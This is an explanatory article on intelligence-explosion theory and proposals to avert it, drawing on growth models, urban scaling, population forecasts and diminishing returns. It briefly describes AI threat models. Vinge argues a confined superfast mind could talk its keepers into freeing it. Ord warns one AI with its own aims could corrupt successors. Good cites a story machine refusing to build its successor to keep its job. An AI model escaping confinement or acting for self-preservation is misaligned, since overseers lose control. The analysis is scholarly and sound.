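# Proposals for averting a runaway intelligence explosion: innovation, human augmentation and deliberate slowing

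## What a runaway intelligence explosion is and what would count as averting it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of very rapid, accelerating growth in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), during which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement (here, "the loop"), whether people still do most of the work or machines do all of it. People who fear a runaway intelligence explosion expect the loop to run too fast for anyone to control the result. To avert this, some propose raising human intelligence so that people keep up, some would put protective technology or safety research first, and others would slow AI development or stop parts of it.

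### Origins of the idea

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician Irving John Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

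He did not want to avert an intelligence explosion. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He borrowed an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested that such a machine would be worth a million times as much, though he cautioned that "the sign is uncertain". His argument therefore depends heavily on the machine being docile, and he did not say in that passage how anyone would ensure this.

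Good also answered two objections. B. V. Bowden had argued on British television that nobody would bother to build a machine with ordinary human intelligence, since it is cheaper to produce human brains by having children. Good replied that if such a machine were possible, one that cost twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent. The other objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good thought the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

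The argument has a gap that neither reply closes. Suppose every machine can design a better successor, but the gains shrink from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, then to 2.5 per cent, and so on. The sequence never ends, yet capability levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point. An explosion needs gains that hold up as the loop repeats, and the loop must repeat quickly. Most later work concerns one of these two conditions.

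The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the idea more widely known. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) forecast that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based this mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will speed up, and even more intelligent entities will be created in even less time. Besides AI, he thought such intelligence could come from networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain.

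Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Vinge's predicted window has four years left. Vinge also described how his prediction might fail. Hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work it required. Powerful machines would exist, but there would be no feedback loop of machines designing better machines, so rapid progress would not follow.

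### Three meanings of "singularity"

Vinge called the event a singularity, but the term was older. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technological progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history, beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. *An overview of models of technological singularity*, by Anders Sandberg, later listed nine meanings of the term. Most of them fall into three groups, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already distinguished in a 2007 MIRI blog post.

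One meaning is accelerating change, in which technology helps to make more technology, so the future will bring more change than the recent past did. In the strong form, which Yudkowsky associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves that a forecaster can use to predict the date AI will arrive.

Another idea is that there is a limit to prediction. On this view, every technology so far has come from human brains, so once something smarter is at work, the future will differ in kind from anything people have known. The strong version is that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do without being at least as smart. Yudkowsky thinks this is what Vinge originally meant, though Vinge's essay also contains the feedback argument.

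The remaining meaning is the intelligence explosion proper, the claim that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version of this claim, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a critical nuclear chain reaction, and the process produces superintelligence before it reaches a physical limit.

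Yudkowsky observed that the modest versions of these claims support one another while the strong versions conflict. For example, anyone who extends today's hardware trend to 2099 assumes that smarter-than-human minds would neither change the trend nor make it unpredictable. The distinction also affects what a policy could avert. Accelerating change in general has no single event that a policy could block, and a limit to prediction is not in itself a harm, since people might pass it safely. An intelligence explosion is a process with distinct parts, and a proposal can target one of them. It is therefore clearer to use "intelligence explosion" for the process and "technological singularity" for the point at which change outruns human prediction or control, which most authors expect the process to cause.

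Sandberg lists one more meaning, infinite progress in finite time, and notes that few if any people find it plausible. But critics who assume a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

### The growth exponent

The mathematical kind of singularity comes from an equation that modellers commonly use for the loop. Let A stand for some measure of AI capability and dA/dt for the speed at which it rises. Then

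dA/dt = k·A^r

where k is a constant and r, the growth exponent, sets how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. At r = 0 capability climbs in a straight line. Between 0 and 1 it climbs faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential. At exactly 1 it grows exponentially, like money at a fixed rate of interest. Above 1 it follows a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

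The difference shows in the doubling times, each of which is 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before it. The table below starts from A = 1 with k = 0.1 a year.

| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | never |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | never |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | year 10 |

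In theory, any exponent above 1 makes growth reach infinity in finite time, but it does not by itself mean that anything dramatic will happen soon. With r = 1.001 and the same k, reaching infinity takes 10,000 years, and after fifty years the curve is little more than 1 per cent above an ordinary exponential.

Where would a value of r come from? The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces a common answer to the economist Charles Jones, who modelled the growth of ideas in 1995 with the equation

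dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here L is research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The parameter λ, which is at most 1, measures how much output rises with extra labour. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, so with λ = 0.5, doubling the workforce raises output by only about 41 per cent. The parameter β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. With a fixed human workforce and β above zero, growth cannot even be exponential.

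Automation changes the labour term. Suppose that AI systems can do research as well as people can, and let A measure how efficiently they turn computing power into work. The effective workforce is then L = C·A, where C is the computing power that a developer devotes to AI research. Put this into Jones's equation and it becomes

dA/dt = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If C is constant, so is everything in front of A, and the equation has the original form with r = 1 + λ − β. Better AI now supplies more researchers, and the exponent exceeds 1 when λ > β, meaning that the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

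Some papers instead define r as the ratio λ/β. Since β is positive, λ/β exceeds 1 exactly when 1 + λ − β does, but away from that threshold the two values usually differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, 1 + λ − β is 1.2 and λ/β is 1.5, so anyone comparing estimates across papers has to check which definition each paper uses.

Ord cautions that, because A measures efficiency, the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not yet in intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter. The derivation also assumes constant computing power, which leaves out another source of growth. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes a software loop from loops that run through chip technology and chip production. An explosion that the software loop cannot drive alone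 might still occur with help from the others.

### Why the length of the loop matters

Economists and physicists have applied equations with the same runaway behaviour to human populations and cities without expecting either to become infinite. Infinities in a growth model usually mark the point where some factor outside the model takes over. Sandberg compares them to the infinities in theories of gravity, which mark the limits of those theories without discrediting them elsewhere. Ord accepts this and also asks whether the loop could follow such a curve even in principle.

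He first separates two kinds of growth that coincide in the standard equation. Growth is super-exponential if its percentage rate rises without limit, and singular if the model carries it to infinity at a finite date. When dA/dt is a power of A, all super-exponential growth is singular. But if dA/dt equals A·log(A), capability grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is extremely fast but never reaches infinity. Each small gain in A takes a time inversely proportional to the current speed, and growth is singular only if those times add up to a finite total as A rises to infinity.

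Ord then drops the assumption that improvement is continuous. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker builds in steps because the sound takes a moment to cross the room. AI development also happens in steps, some lasting months or years, because people or AI systems have to design, train and test the next system. Each trip around the loop adds an amount that depends on current capability, A. Even if that amount is A², which gives hyperbolic growth in the continuous version, capability remains finite after any finite number of trips. Starting from 1, it goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in five trips.

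The outcome therefore depends on how many trips fit into a given period. Ord calls the time one trip takes the "generation time". If it never falls below some minimum, only finitely many trips fit before any date, and singular growth is impossible however large the gain from each trip. If the generation time shrinks towards zero, it must shrink fast enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite period. Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after Zeno's paradoxes of infinite division. Trips that last 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet it because they add up to two years, while trips that last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on do not, because their total grows without limit. The only other requirement of Ord's theorem is that capability grows without bound as the trips accumulate.

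The two requirements cannot compensate for each other. Ord contrasts a loop whose gains are astronomically large but whose generation time shrinks as 1/n with a loop that adds only 1/n to capability in its nth generation but whose generation time shrinks as 1/n^1.01. Only the second loop reaches infinite capability in finite time. On this account, a singularity depends on how quickly the generation time shrinks, and the size of each improvement hardly matters.

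Ord's clearest illustration goes back to *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985). In Ord's simplified version, AI systems do the research that doubles the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the following one three months. The intervals add up to four years, so computing speed becomes infinite at year 4. Solomonoff's model began with computing costs that halved every four years, and made the rate of improvement proportional to the combined community of human and artificial computer scientists. It reached infinity after 4.62 years if a year's investment at starting prices bought machines equal to the whole human community, after 11.11 years at a tenth of that spending, and after 21.51 years at a hundredth.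 Like Ord, Solomonoff read the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down before that point.

The table shows computing speed, as a multiple of its starting value, if no doubling can take less than three months. It includes a one-year minimum for comparison.

| Time elapsed | No floor | Three-month floor | One-year floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 | 4 |
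| 3.5 years | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 3.75 years | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 | 8 |
| 5 years | – | 512 | 16 |

With the three-month floor, speed no longer becomes infinite. Once the doubling time reaches the floor, speed grows exponentially, sixteenfold every year. Total growth is 32-fold at year 4 and 512-fold at year 5. Without the floor, growth reaches 512-fold a few days before year 4, so the floor delays that milestone by about a year.

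Ord thinks there is very likely a floor on the generation time, the time each round of improvement takes. A loop in which AI redesigns the software tools around a model can take seconds, one that improves training takes months, and one that runs through a new generation of chip-making equipment takes decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and he expects them to run out of improvements if nothing else changes. He finds it plausible that growth would be exponential at human speed, then super-exponential while automation shortens the loop, then exponential again but much steeper once the generation time reaches its floor, and would finally plateau. How high the plateau would be is an open question. The limits of present-day silicon chips or a lack of training data might stop growth far below the limits of intelligence itself.

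None of this makes the process safe, as Ord acknowledges. Even if automation only made AI research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. Solomonoff had imagined a more extreme case, in which the scientific community became a hundred times as large. He asked readers to picture relativity, aircraft, quantum mechanics, fission power, lasers and digital computers all arriving in a single year, and observed that people had managed nuclear energy badly even with decades to think about it. Ord's concerns are more specific to AI. Capabilities would probably accelerate more than safety research, company deliberations or society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between releases would leave less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. A developer a few months ahead might gain a decisive lead,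 and a single AI system with aims of its own could corrupt every system it helped build.

People living through the process would also struggle to tell what kind of growth was under way. Monthly growth of 10 per cent, then 20, then 30 looks hyperbolic, but if that pattern continued the curve would never reach infinity. Whether growth is singular depends on the whole course of the curve, so measurements over a limited period cannot settle it. The apparent kind of growth also depends on the scale used, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence in general. Chess programs, for example, have improved at a roughly constant rate on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Policymakers who wait for proof of an intelligence explosion before acting may therefore never get it, or may get it too late.

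### Three aims that "averting" can mean

Ord's reasons for concern are the speed of change relative to people's ability to respond and what the resulting systems do, rather than the mathematical singularity itself. A minimum generation time would avert the singularity, and physics might already impose one. Three different aims follow, and proposals for "averting" an explosion often pursue different ones.

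One aim is to prevent the loop from closing by keeping people a necessary part of AI research, so that better AI does not translate directly into faster improvement of AI. Even without any policy, the loop might not close if ideas get harder to find faster than AI adds research labour. Success is hard to define because the loop can close by degrees, and AI already helps to write code for new AI systems and run experiments on them. There is also more than one loop. Davidson and colleagues expect automation to reach the software loop first and chip production last, and a ban that covered only one loop would leave the others open. Vinge argued that prevention by law is futile, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. The strength of his argument depends on whether rivals can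 bind one another to a ban.

A different aim is to slow the loop without stopping it. In the model this means a smaller k, a longer generation time or a smaller gain from each trip. Ord mentions several possible restrictions, including monthly limits on capability gains and enforced pauses at set levels of capability, and suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times. In the table, a compulsory interval of a year between generations, instead of three months, cuts growth at year 5 from 512-fold to 16-fold. But a rule about intervals would not stop a developer from gaining more from each trip, and the sequence from 1 to 3,263,442 needed only five trips. A limit on intervals therefore needs to be combined with a limit on gains, which requires an agreed measure of capability.

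The third aim is to make the outcome safe, however fast it comes. Proposals of this kind try to meet Good's proviso about docility. They can leave r, k and the generation time unchanged and still succeed, if the systems that emerge remain under human control or act well without it. Vinge considered two methods, confinement and rules, and doubted both. He argued that a confined mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would, over years of its own time, come up with advice for them that incidentally set it free. He also thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a system less capable than its rivals, and that competition would favour the rivals. What hope he had rested on the starting conditions, and he compared humanity to someone who sets off an avalanche and has some choice about where to push.

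These aims can support one another, as when a slower loop leaves more time for safety work, but they can also conflict. Using AI systems to research how to make later systems safe requires systems that are good at AI research, which advocates of prevention hope to avoid. Human augmentation, which means raising human cognitive ability through devices or biology, does not fit neatly under any of the three aims. Vinge counted amplified human intelligence as another route to the singularity, so by his definition augmentation would not avert it. Augmentation counts as a response only if the worry is that people will lose control.

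*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy (2015), instead classifies proposals by where they act. It reviews proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and divides them into societal action, external constraints on what an AI can do, and AI systems that are safe because of their internal design. Measures in the same category can have different aims. A law is societal action whether it forbids automated AI research, spaces out generations of AI or pays for safety work, so two people can agree on regulation and still disagree about whether the self-improvement loop should ever run. Measures in different categories can also share an aim. Vinge's sealed-off machine is an external constraint and his built-in rules are part of internal design, but both are meant to make the outcome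 safe.

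## Successive innovations as a way past a growth singularity

Most proposals for averting an intelligence explosion try to restrain AI or make it safe. Research on cities suggests that a society with runaway growth could instead get past a singularity by innovating repeatedly, each time before growth breaks down. The idea comes from a group that includes the physicists Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West. *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2007) bases it on data about how wages, patents, roads and crime vary with city size. The theory concerns human populations, and innovation may play a different role in AI.

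### How city outputs scale with population

For each measure, the group fitted the equation

Y = Y0·N^β

where N is a city's population, Y is the quantity measured, Y0 is a constant that sets its overall level, and β is the scaling exponent. If β is 1, a city with twice the population has twice as much of the quantity. If β is above 1, larger cities have more of it per person, and if β is below 1, they have less. The table gives some of the measured exponents.

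| Measure | Country and year | β | Effect of doubling the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patents | US, 2001 | 1.27 | 2.41 times as many |
| Serious crimes | US, 2003 | 1.16 | 2.23 times as many |
| Economic output (GDP) | China, 2002 | 1.15 | 2.22 times as much |
| Total wages | US, 2002 | 1.12 | 2.17 times as much |
| Housing | US, 1990 | 1.00 | 2.00 times as much |
| Road surface | Germany, 2002 | 0.83 | 1.78 times as much |
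| Petrol stations | US, 2001 | 0.77 | 1.71 times as many |

Housing and jobs serve individual needs and grow in step with population. Roads and cables are shared, so a larger city needs less of them per person. Wealth, invention, crime and disease depend on contact between people, and Bettencourt and colleagues attribute their exponents above 1 to how these contacts multiply in large cities. They also predicted that life should get faster as cities grow, whereas large animals live more slowly than small ones. Walking speeds in cities around the world fit this prediction. They rise with population to the power 0.09, which implies that people in a city of ten million walk about 23 per cent faster than people in a city of one million.

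### The growth equation and its resets

To turn these exponents into a theory of growth, the group assumed that a city spends its resources on maintaining the people it has and on adding new ones. Let Y now stand for the resources available per unit of time. Let R be the amount needed to maintain one person per unit of time, and E the amount needed to add one person. Then Y = R·N + E·(dN/dt), where dN/dt is the speed at which the population grows. Substituting Y0·N^β for Y and rearranging gives

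dN/dt = (Y0/E)·N^β − (R/E)·N

If β is below 1, the resources needed for maintenance eventually match the resources available, and the population levels off. If β is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If β is above 1, each additional person raises the resources available per head, so growth is faster than exponential and the population becomes infinite at a finite date. The AI equation behaves the same way when its growth exponent is above 1.

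The time left before that date has a simple form if maintenance is small enough to neglect:

time left = E / [(β − 1)·Y0·N^(β−1)]

A larger starting population N leaves less time before the singularity. *Universities Scale Like Cities* gives a typical exponent β of about 1.15 for social and economic measures in urban areas of roughly 100,000 to ten million people. With that exponent, a tenfold larger starting population multiplies the time left by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71. A city of ten million therefore has about 71 per cent of the time of a city of one million, and a city of a hundred million has about half.

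No real city becomes infinite, because something runs short first. In the equation, a shortage lowers Y0 or raises R. When β is above 1, a city grows only if its population exceeds (R/Y0)^(1/(β−1)), since a smaller one cannot produce enough to maintain itself. At β = 1.15 the exponent 1/(β−1) is 6.7, so a 10 per cent fall in Y0 doubles the minimum population. Once a city is below the minimum, the feedback that drove its growth runs in reverse, because losing people lowers its output per person, which makes it shrink faster.

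Bettencourt and colleagues argue that a city can avoid this outcome through an innovation large enough to change the parameters of the equation. Growth then starts again from the current population on a new curve, which reaches infinity at a later date. But the new curve starts from a larger population, so the city has less time before it needs the next innovation. For a city of about a million people, the group estimated an interval of at most a few decades.

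The equation's growth rate depends only on the current population and the parameters, so restarting it with the same Y0, R and E would not change the date when the city's population becomes infinite. That date moves back only if growth has slowed in the meantime or the new parameters make growth slower. On the most natural reading, scarcity slows the city for a while and the innovation then restores its earlier rate of growth, so the delay comes from the slowdown rather than the innovation.

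The history of New York loosely fits this pattern. Bettencourt and colleagues found successive, ever shorter periods of faster-than-exponential growth there, separated by brief slowdowns, and fitted them with β = 1.09. However, a fit to one city cannot justify a large step in the theory. The growth equation takes exponents estimated by comparing different cities at about the same time and applies them to a single city as it grows, but a town that doubles in size may not come to resemble a city that was already twice as large.

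Researchers also dispute whether the exponents depend on how city boundaries are drawn. To avoid arbitrary political borders, Bettencourt and colleagues defined a city as a single labour market, made up of an urban core and the surrounding districts from which many people commute. They used metropolitan statistical areas in the US and comparable units elsewhere, and acknowledged that better definitions were desirable. Critics of urban scaling argue that a different commuting threshold or minimum density can change the exponents. For example, if a city of ten million produces 200 times as much as a city of 100,000, the exponent is about 1.15. If a wider boundary adds two million residents to the larger city but no measured output, the exponent falls to about 1.11.

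Such a change in the exponent would hardly matter for town planning, but it matters for the singularity, which depends on the small difference β − 1. At an exponent of 1.11, a tenfold larger population leaves 78 per cent of the time before the singularity, instead of 71 per cent. At 1.00 there is no singularity and no need for ever faster resets. The published confidence intervals do not settle which exponent is right, because they measure the scatter of cities around the line for one choice of boundaries.

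### Whether the intervals add up to a finite total

If the theory is right and every innovation arrives on time, Ord's condition on the generation time of AI systems also applies to the intervals between innovations. When those intervals add up to a finite time, the city needs infinitely many innovations by a fixed date, and the resets have only moved the singularity from population to innovation.

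*Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* (Wong and Bartlett, 2022) states that the total length of the intervals is infinite when β is between 1 and 2, as it is in modern cities, and finite when β is above 2. This holds if each cycle adds the same number of people. With β = 1.15 and a million people added per cycle, the second, third and fourth intervals are 90, 85 and 81 per cent as long as the first. The intervals shrink so slowly that their total grows without limit.

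The answer changes if each cycle multiplies the population by the same factor. With tenfold growth per cycle, each interval is 71 per cent as long as the one before, and the total is 3.4 times the first interval. If the first lasted fifty years, the infinite series of cycles would end after about 170 years. As long as the growth factor is constant, the total is finite for any β above 1.

The second assumption suits the theory better. If a population grows by a fixed number per cycle, and the cycles shorten as slowly as they do at β = 1.15, its long-run growth is only slightly faster than linear, far short of the boom the equation describes. If a city instead innovates whenever it has used up a fixed share of the time left on its curve, it grows by a fixed factor each time, at least while maintenance is negligible. Wong and Bartlett's reassuring result therefore seems to apply mainly to societies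 that have already stopped booming.

They do not find the result very reassuring. Even if the intervals between innovations add up to an infinite time, each is shorter than the last, and eventually a new innovation will be due before anyone can produce it. Missing one deadline might be enough to cause a collapse, which they call "asymptotic burnout". They speculate that interactions between artificial agents could push β above 2. They propose that a civilisation notice its trajectory and deliberately give up unbounded growth, and they offer the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals as a small precedent. They present all this as a hypothesis without direct evidence.

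West has drawn a similar conclusion from his own theory. Scientific American's *Why Innovation Won't Defuse the Population Bomb* reports a talk in which he said that continuous growth would eventually require something like an industrial revolution every year. He said this was obviously unsustainable.

### The doomsday equation

World population offers a test of what really happens to a curve of this kind. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation to 24 estimates of world population covering almost two thousand years. As Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, sets it out, the model is

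dN/dt = a0·N^(1+k)

where N is the number of people, a0 is a constant, and the best-fitting value of k is close to 1. The growth rate is therefore roughly proportional to the size of the population, and the solution is a hyperbola:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the date in years. The denominator reaches zero at t = 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. Von Foerster did not believe the population would become infinite. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) explained that he was using the equation to attract attention to population growth.

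Von Foerster expected such a curve because people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can improve its own living conditions instead of merely competing for food. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave this idea a clearer mechanism. In his model, each person is equally likely to have a useful idea and everyone can use it, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the population. Better technology feeds more people, and population rises until income per person returns to subsistence level. Population growth therefore follows technological growth, and both speed up as population rises. In its simplest version the model gives dN/dt proportional to N², almost exactly von Foerster's equation. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) cites Kremer's work among studies that trace the hyperbolic pattern back as far as a million years.

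The forecast did well for three decades. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that it was closer than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the actual population began to lag behind it only around 1993, though Willms puts population still slightly ahead of the forecast in 1994. The gap then widened quickly. When the world reached seven billion people in late October 2011, the equation gave about 12 billion. In mid-2025 the equation gave about 130 billion, whereas the United Nations figure was 8.2 billion, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand as global population could peak* (2026).

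The trend had broken long before the totals diverged. A hyperbolic curve needs the percentage growth rate to keep rising, from about 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 3 per cent in the mid-1990s and 6.6 per cent in late 2011. In UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen dates the peak of the actual growth rate to the early 1960s. It was then a little over 2 per cent, higher than the curve required, so population stayed ahead of the forecast for another thirty years, and the totals alone did not show that growth had stopped accelerating.

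Population growth slowed after the 1960s because births fell, since falling death rates alone would have made the population grow faster. Demographers call this shift from high death and birth rates to low ones the demographic transition. Medicine, hygiene and better food supplies first reduce deaths, especially among children, and the population grows quickly because birth rates are still high. Later, families have fewer children. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége* (2026), a Hungarian news report, links this later fall in births to better survival, contraception and the growth of cities.

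The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK. Women had an average of 2.6 children in 2007 and 2.2 in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* describes a study by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who estimate the 2026 figure at no more than 2.19. They estimate that a stable population needs about 2.20, but concede that the difference is within measurement error. The United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.29 billion in 2084, whereas the economists expect a peak of about nine billion around 2056.

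The trend did not end in the way the theory of successive innovations describes. Scarcity did not cause a collapse, and no faster series of innovations was needed to keep population on the curve. In Kremer's terms, more people still led to more ideas, but more wealth no longer led to more people. Contraception was an innovation that helped cause this change, but it weakened the feedback, whereas a reset in the city model keeps the feedback going.

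Von Foerster had proposed a deliberate mechanism to control the birth rate, which he thought would have to fall by about half. The birth rate later fell by close to that amount, although much of the decline came from decisions by individual families. His equation could not have predicted this, because it merged births and deaths into a single growth rate that depended only on the number of people. Bellina and colleagues argue more generally that such models leave out the outside factors that change a system's course, so the date of the singularity does not indicate when growth will slow. The fitted date also shifts with the data, and they consider it almost impossible to estimate reliably.

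### When combining inventions becomes explosive

In the city model, innovations arrive from outside the equation whenever they are needed to sustain growth. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2014) treats each invention as a combination of earlier ones to find out when innovation itself becomes explosive. Let N now be the number of inventions and k the number of earlier inventions that go into a new one. If inventors can combine any existing inventions equally easily, the rate of invention is proportional to N^k. With k = 2, twice as many inventions offer about four times as many pairs, and N grows hyperbolically, reaching infinity in finite time.

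But old inventions become obsolete. Few engineers today would build on a part for a steam locomotive. The model measures an invention's age by how many inventions have appeared since, and first assumes that its usefulness declines as age^(−γ), where a larger γ means faster obsolescence. For γ below 1, the rate of invention becomes

dN/dt ∝ N^((1−γ)·k)

and a singularity occurs only if (1−γ)·k exceeds 1, that is, if k > 1/(1−γ). When inventors combine two earlier inventions at a time, γ must be below one half. At γ = 0.6 they would have to combine more than 2.5 on average. Faster obsolescence can therefore prevent an explosion, unless inventions also draw on more predecessors.

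That form of ageing never makes an old invention entirely useless. Solé and colleagues also tried exponential ageing, in which an invention's usefulness declines by a constant percentage with each later invention. Inventors can then effectively draw on only a limited stock of recent work, about half a million patents in one example. Growth looks hyperbolic while the total number of inventions is smaller than this stock. Once the total is much larger, the number of usable combinations stops rising and invention continues at a constant annual rate, however many inventions are combined at a time. Old inventions form what the paper calls a "black hole" at the centre of technology.

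Data have not shown which form of ageing is closer to the truth. When Solé and colleagues fitted the simple hyperbolic model to US patents from 1980 onwards, they got a singularity in 2027. They cautioned that the result depends on which years are included, and that changes at the patent office affect the counts. Earlier periods gave much lower growth exponents, about 1 during the industrial revolution and about 0.5 afterwards. Bellina and colleagues read the US patent record as exponential since about 1860, with no singularity. Patent counts also give a trivial invention the same weight as the transistor. Since exponential ageing produces a hyperbola at first, even a perfect hyperbolic fit would not show that the trend will last.

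### Where the analogy with AI breaks down

A city needs innovation because growth uses up resources. But in an intelligence explosion, innovation itself is what accelerates, so a new breakthrough would be part of the runaway process rather than a way to escape it.

The two cases also differ in what people want to prevent. Bettencourt and West want to keep growth going and avoid stagnation and collapse, whereas someone worried about an intelligence explosion might welcome stagnation. If a lack of electricity or training data slowed AI development, an invention that relieved the shortage would act like a reset in the city model and let acceleration resume. Applying the remedy of successive innovations literally would therefore make an explosion more likely.

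West's requirement of a revolution every year makes the problem worse. Human researchers could hardly keep up that pace, but AI systems that do research might. A society that relied on them to meet ever shorter deadlines would have to keep using AI to improve AI to postpone its other crises. Obsolescence might slow this loop, as in the model of exponential ageing, but that model assumes that inventors try out new combinations at a fixed speed. If AI systems tried out the combinations, and better systems did so faster, growth would not necessarily become linear.

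Innovation could still help people cope with powerful AI, but that would depend on choosing which innovations come first, and the city model treats all major innovations alike. The demographic transition is a more useful precedent. Population growth stopped accelerating when people no longer turned extra wealth into extra children. The equivalent for AI would be developers no longer turning better AI into more AI research, perhaps by using their computing power for other purposes. Parents had their own reasons to choose smaller families, such as the cost of raising and educating each child, but an AI company that holds back from automating its research may fall behind its competitors. The same change is therefore unlikely to happen by itself unless further research stops being worthwhile.

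## Relying on diminishing returns to stop the loop

If each round of AI research yielded less than the one before, developers would eventually have little reason to use better AI for further research. The loop would then stall without anyone having to slow it, forbid it or keep up with it. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) gives a detailed philosophical argument for expecting this, but concludes only that predictions of explosive growth lack support. Whether people can rely on a stall also depends on how early it comes.

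### Why growth might run out

Thorstad disputes the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the average human's by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, but he doubts the predicted growth. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, whereas a model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2014 reaches that point in under eighteen months. Thorstad thinks only very strong evidence should persuade anyone of such growth, and he gives four reasons to expect less.

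The main reason to expect diminishing returns is that good ideas become harder to find. Research can be compared to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, US regulators approved over forty drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Computer chips followed the same pattern. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. On this view, artificial researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem itself, regardless of who works on it.

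Thorstad adds that even a slow decline in research productivity becomes large over many trips around the loop. That is true, but where capability levels off depends heavily on the size of the early gains. Suppose each gain is 5 per cent smaller than the one before. If the first trip improves capability by 10 per cent, capability levels off at about seven times its starting value. If the first trip improves it by 50 per cent, it levels off at more than 7,000 times its starting value.

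Bottlenecks are another reason. A process can go no faster than its slowest necessary step allows. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole becomes faster by the factor

1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

With p = 0.9, the overall speedup is about 5 when s is 10, and it never exceeds 10 however large s becomes. Thorstad expects both software and hardware to have steps that are hard to speed up. Search algorithms and neural networks may already be close to the best possible performance, and better hardware requires mines, factories and power supplies that nobody can suddenly build thousands of times faster. However, a tenfold limit would still allow the decade of progress per year that worries Ord.

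Chip improvements also face physical and financial limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if they carry too much energy, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Thorstad infers that any way of improving AI will eventually meet similar limits. Few would dispute that limits will come eventually, but the ones he describes concern chips, and better software could get more out of existing chips.

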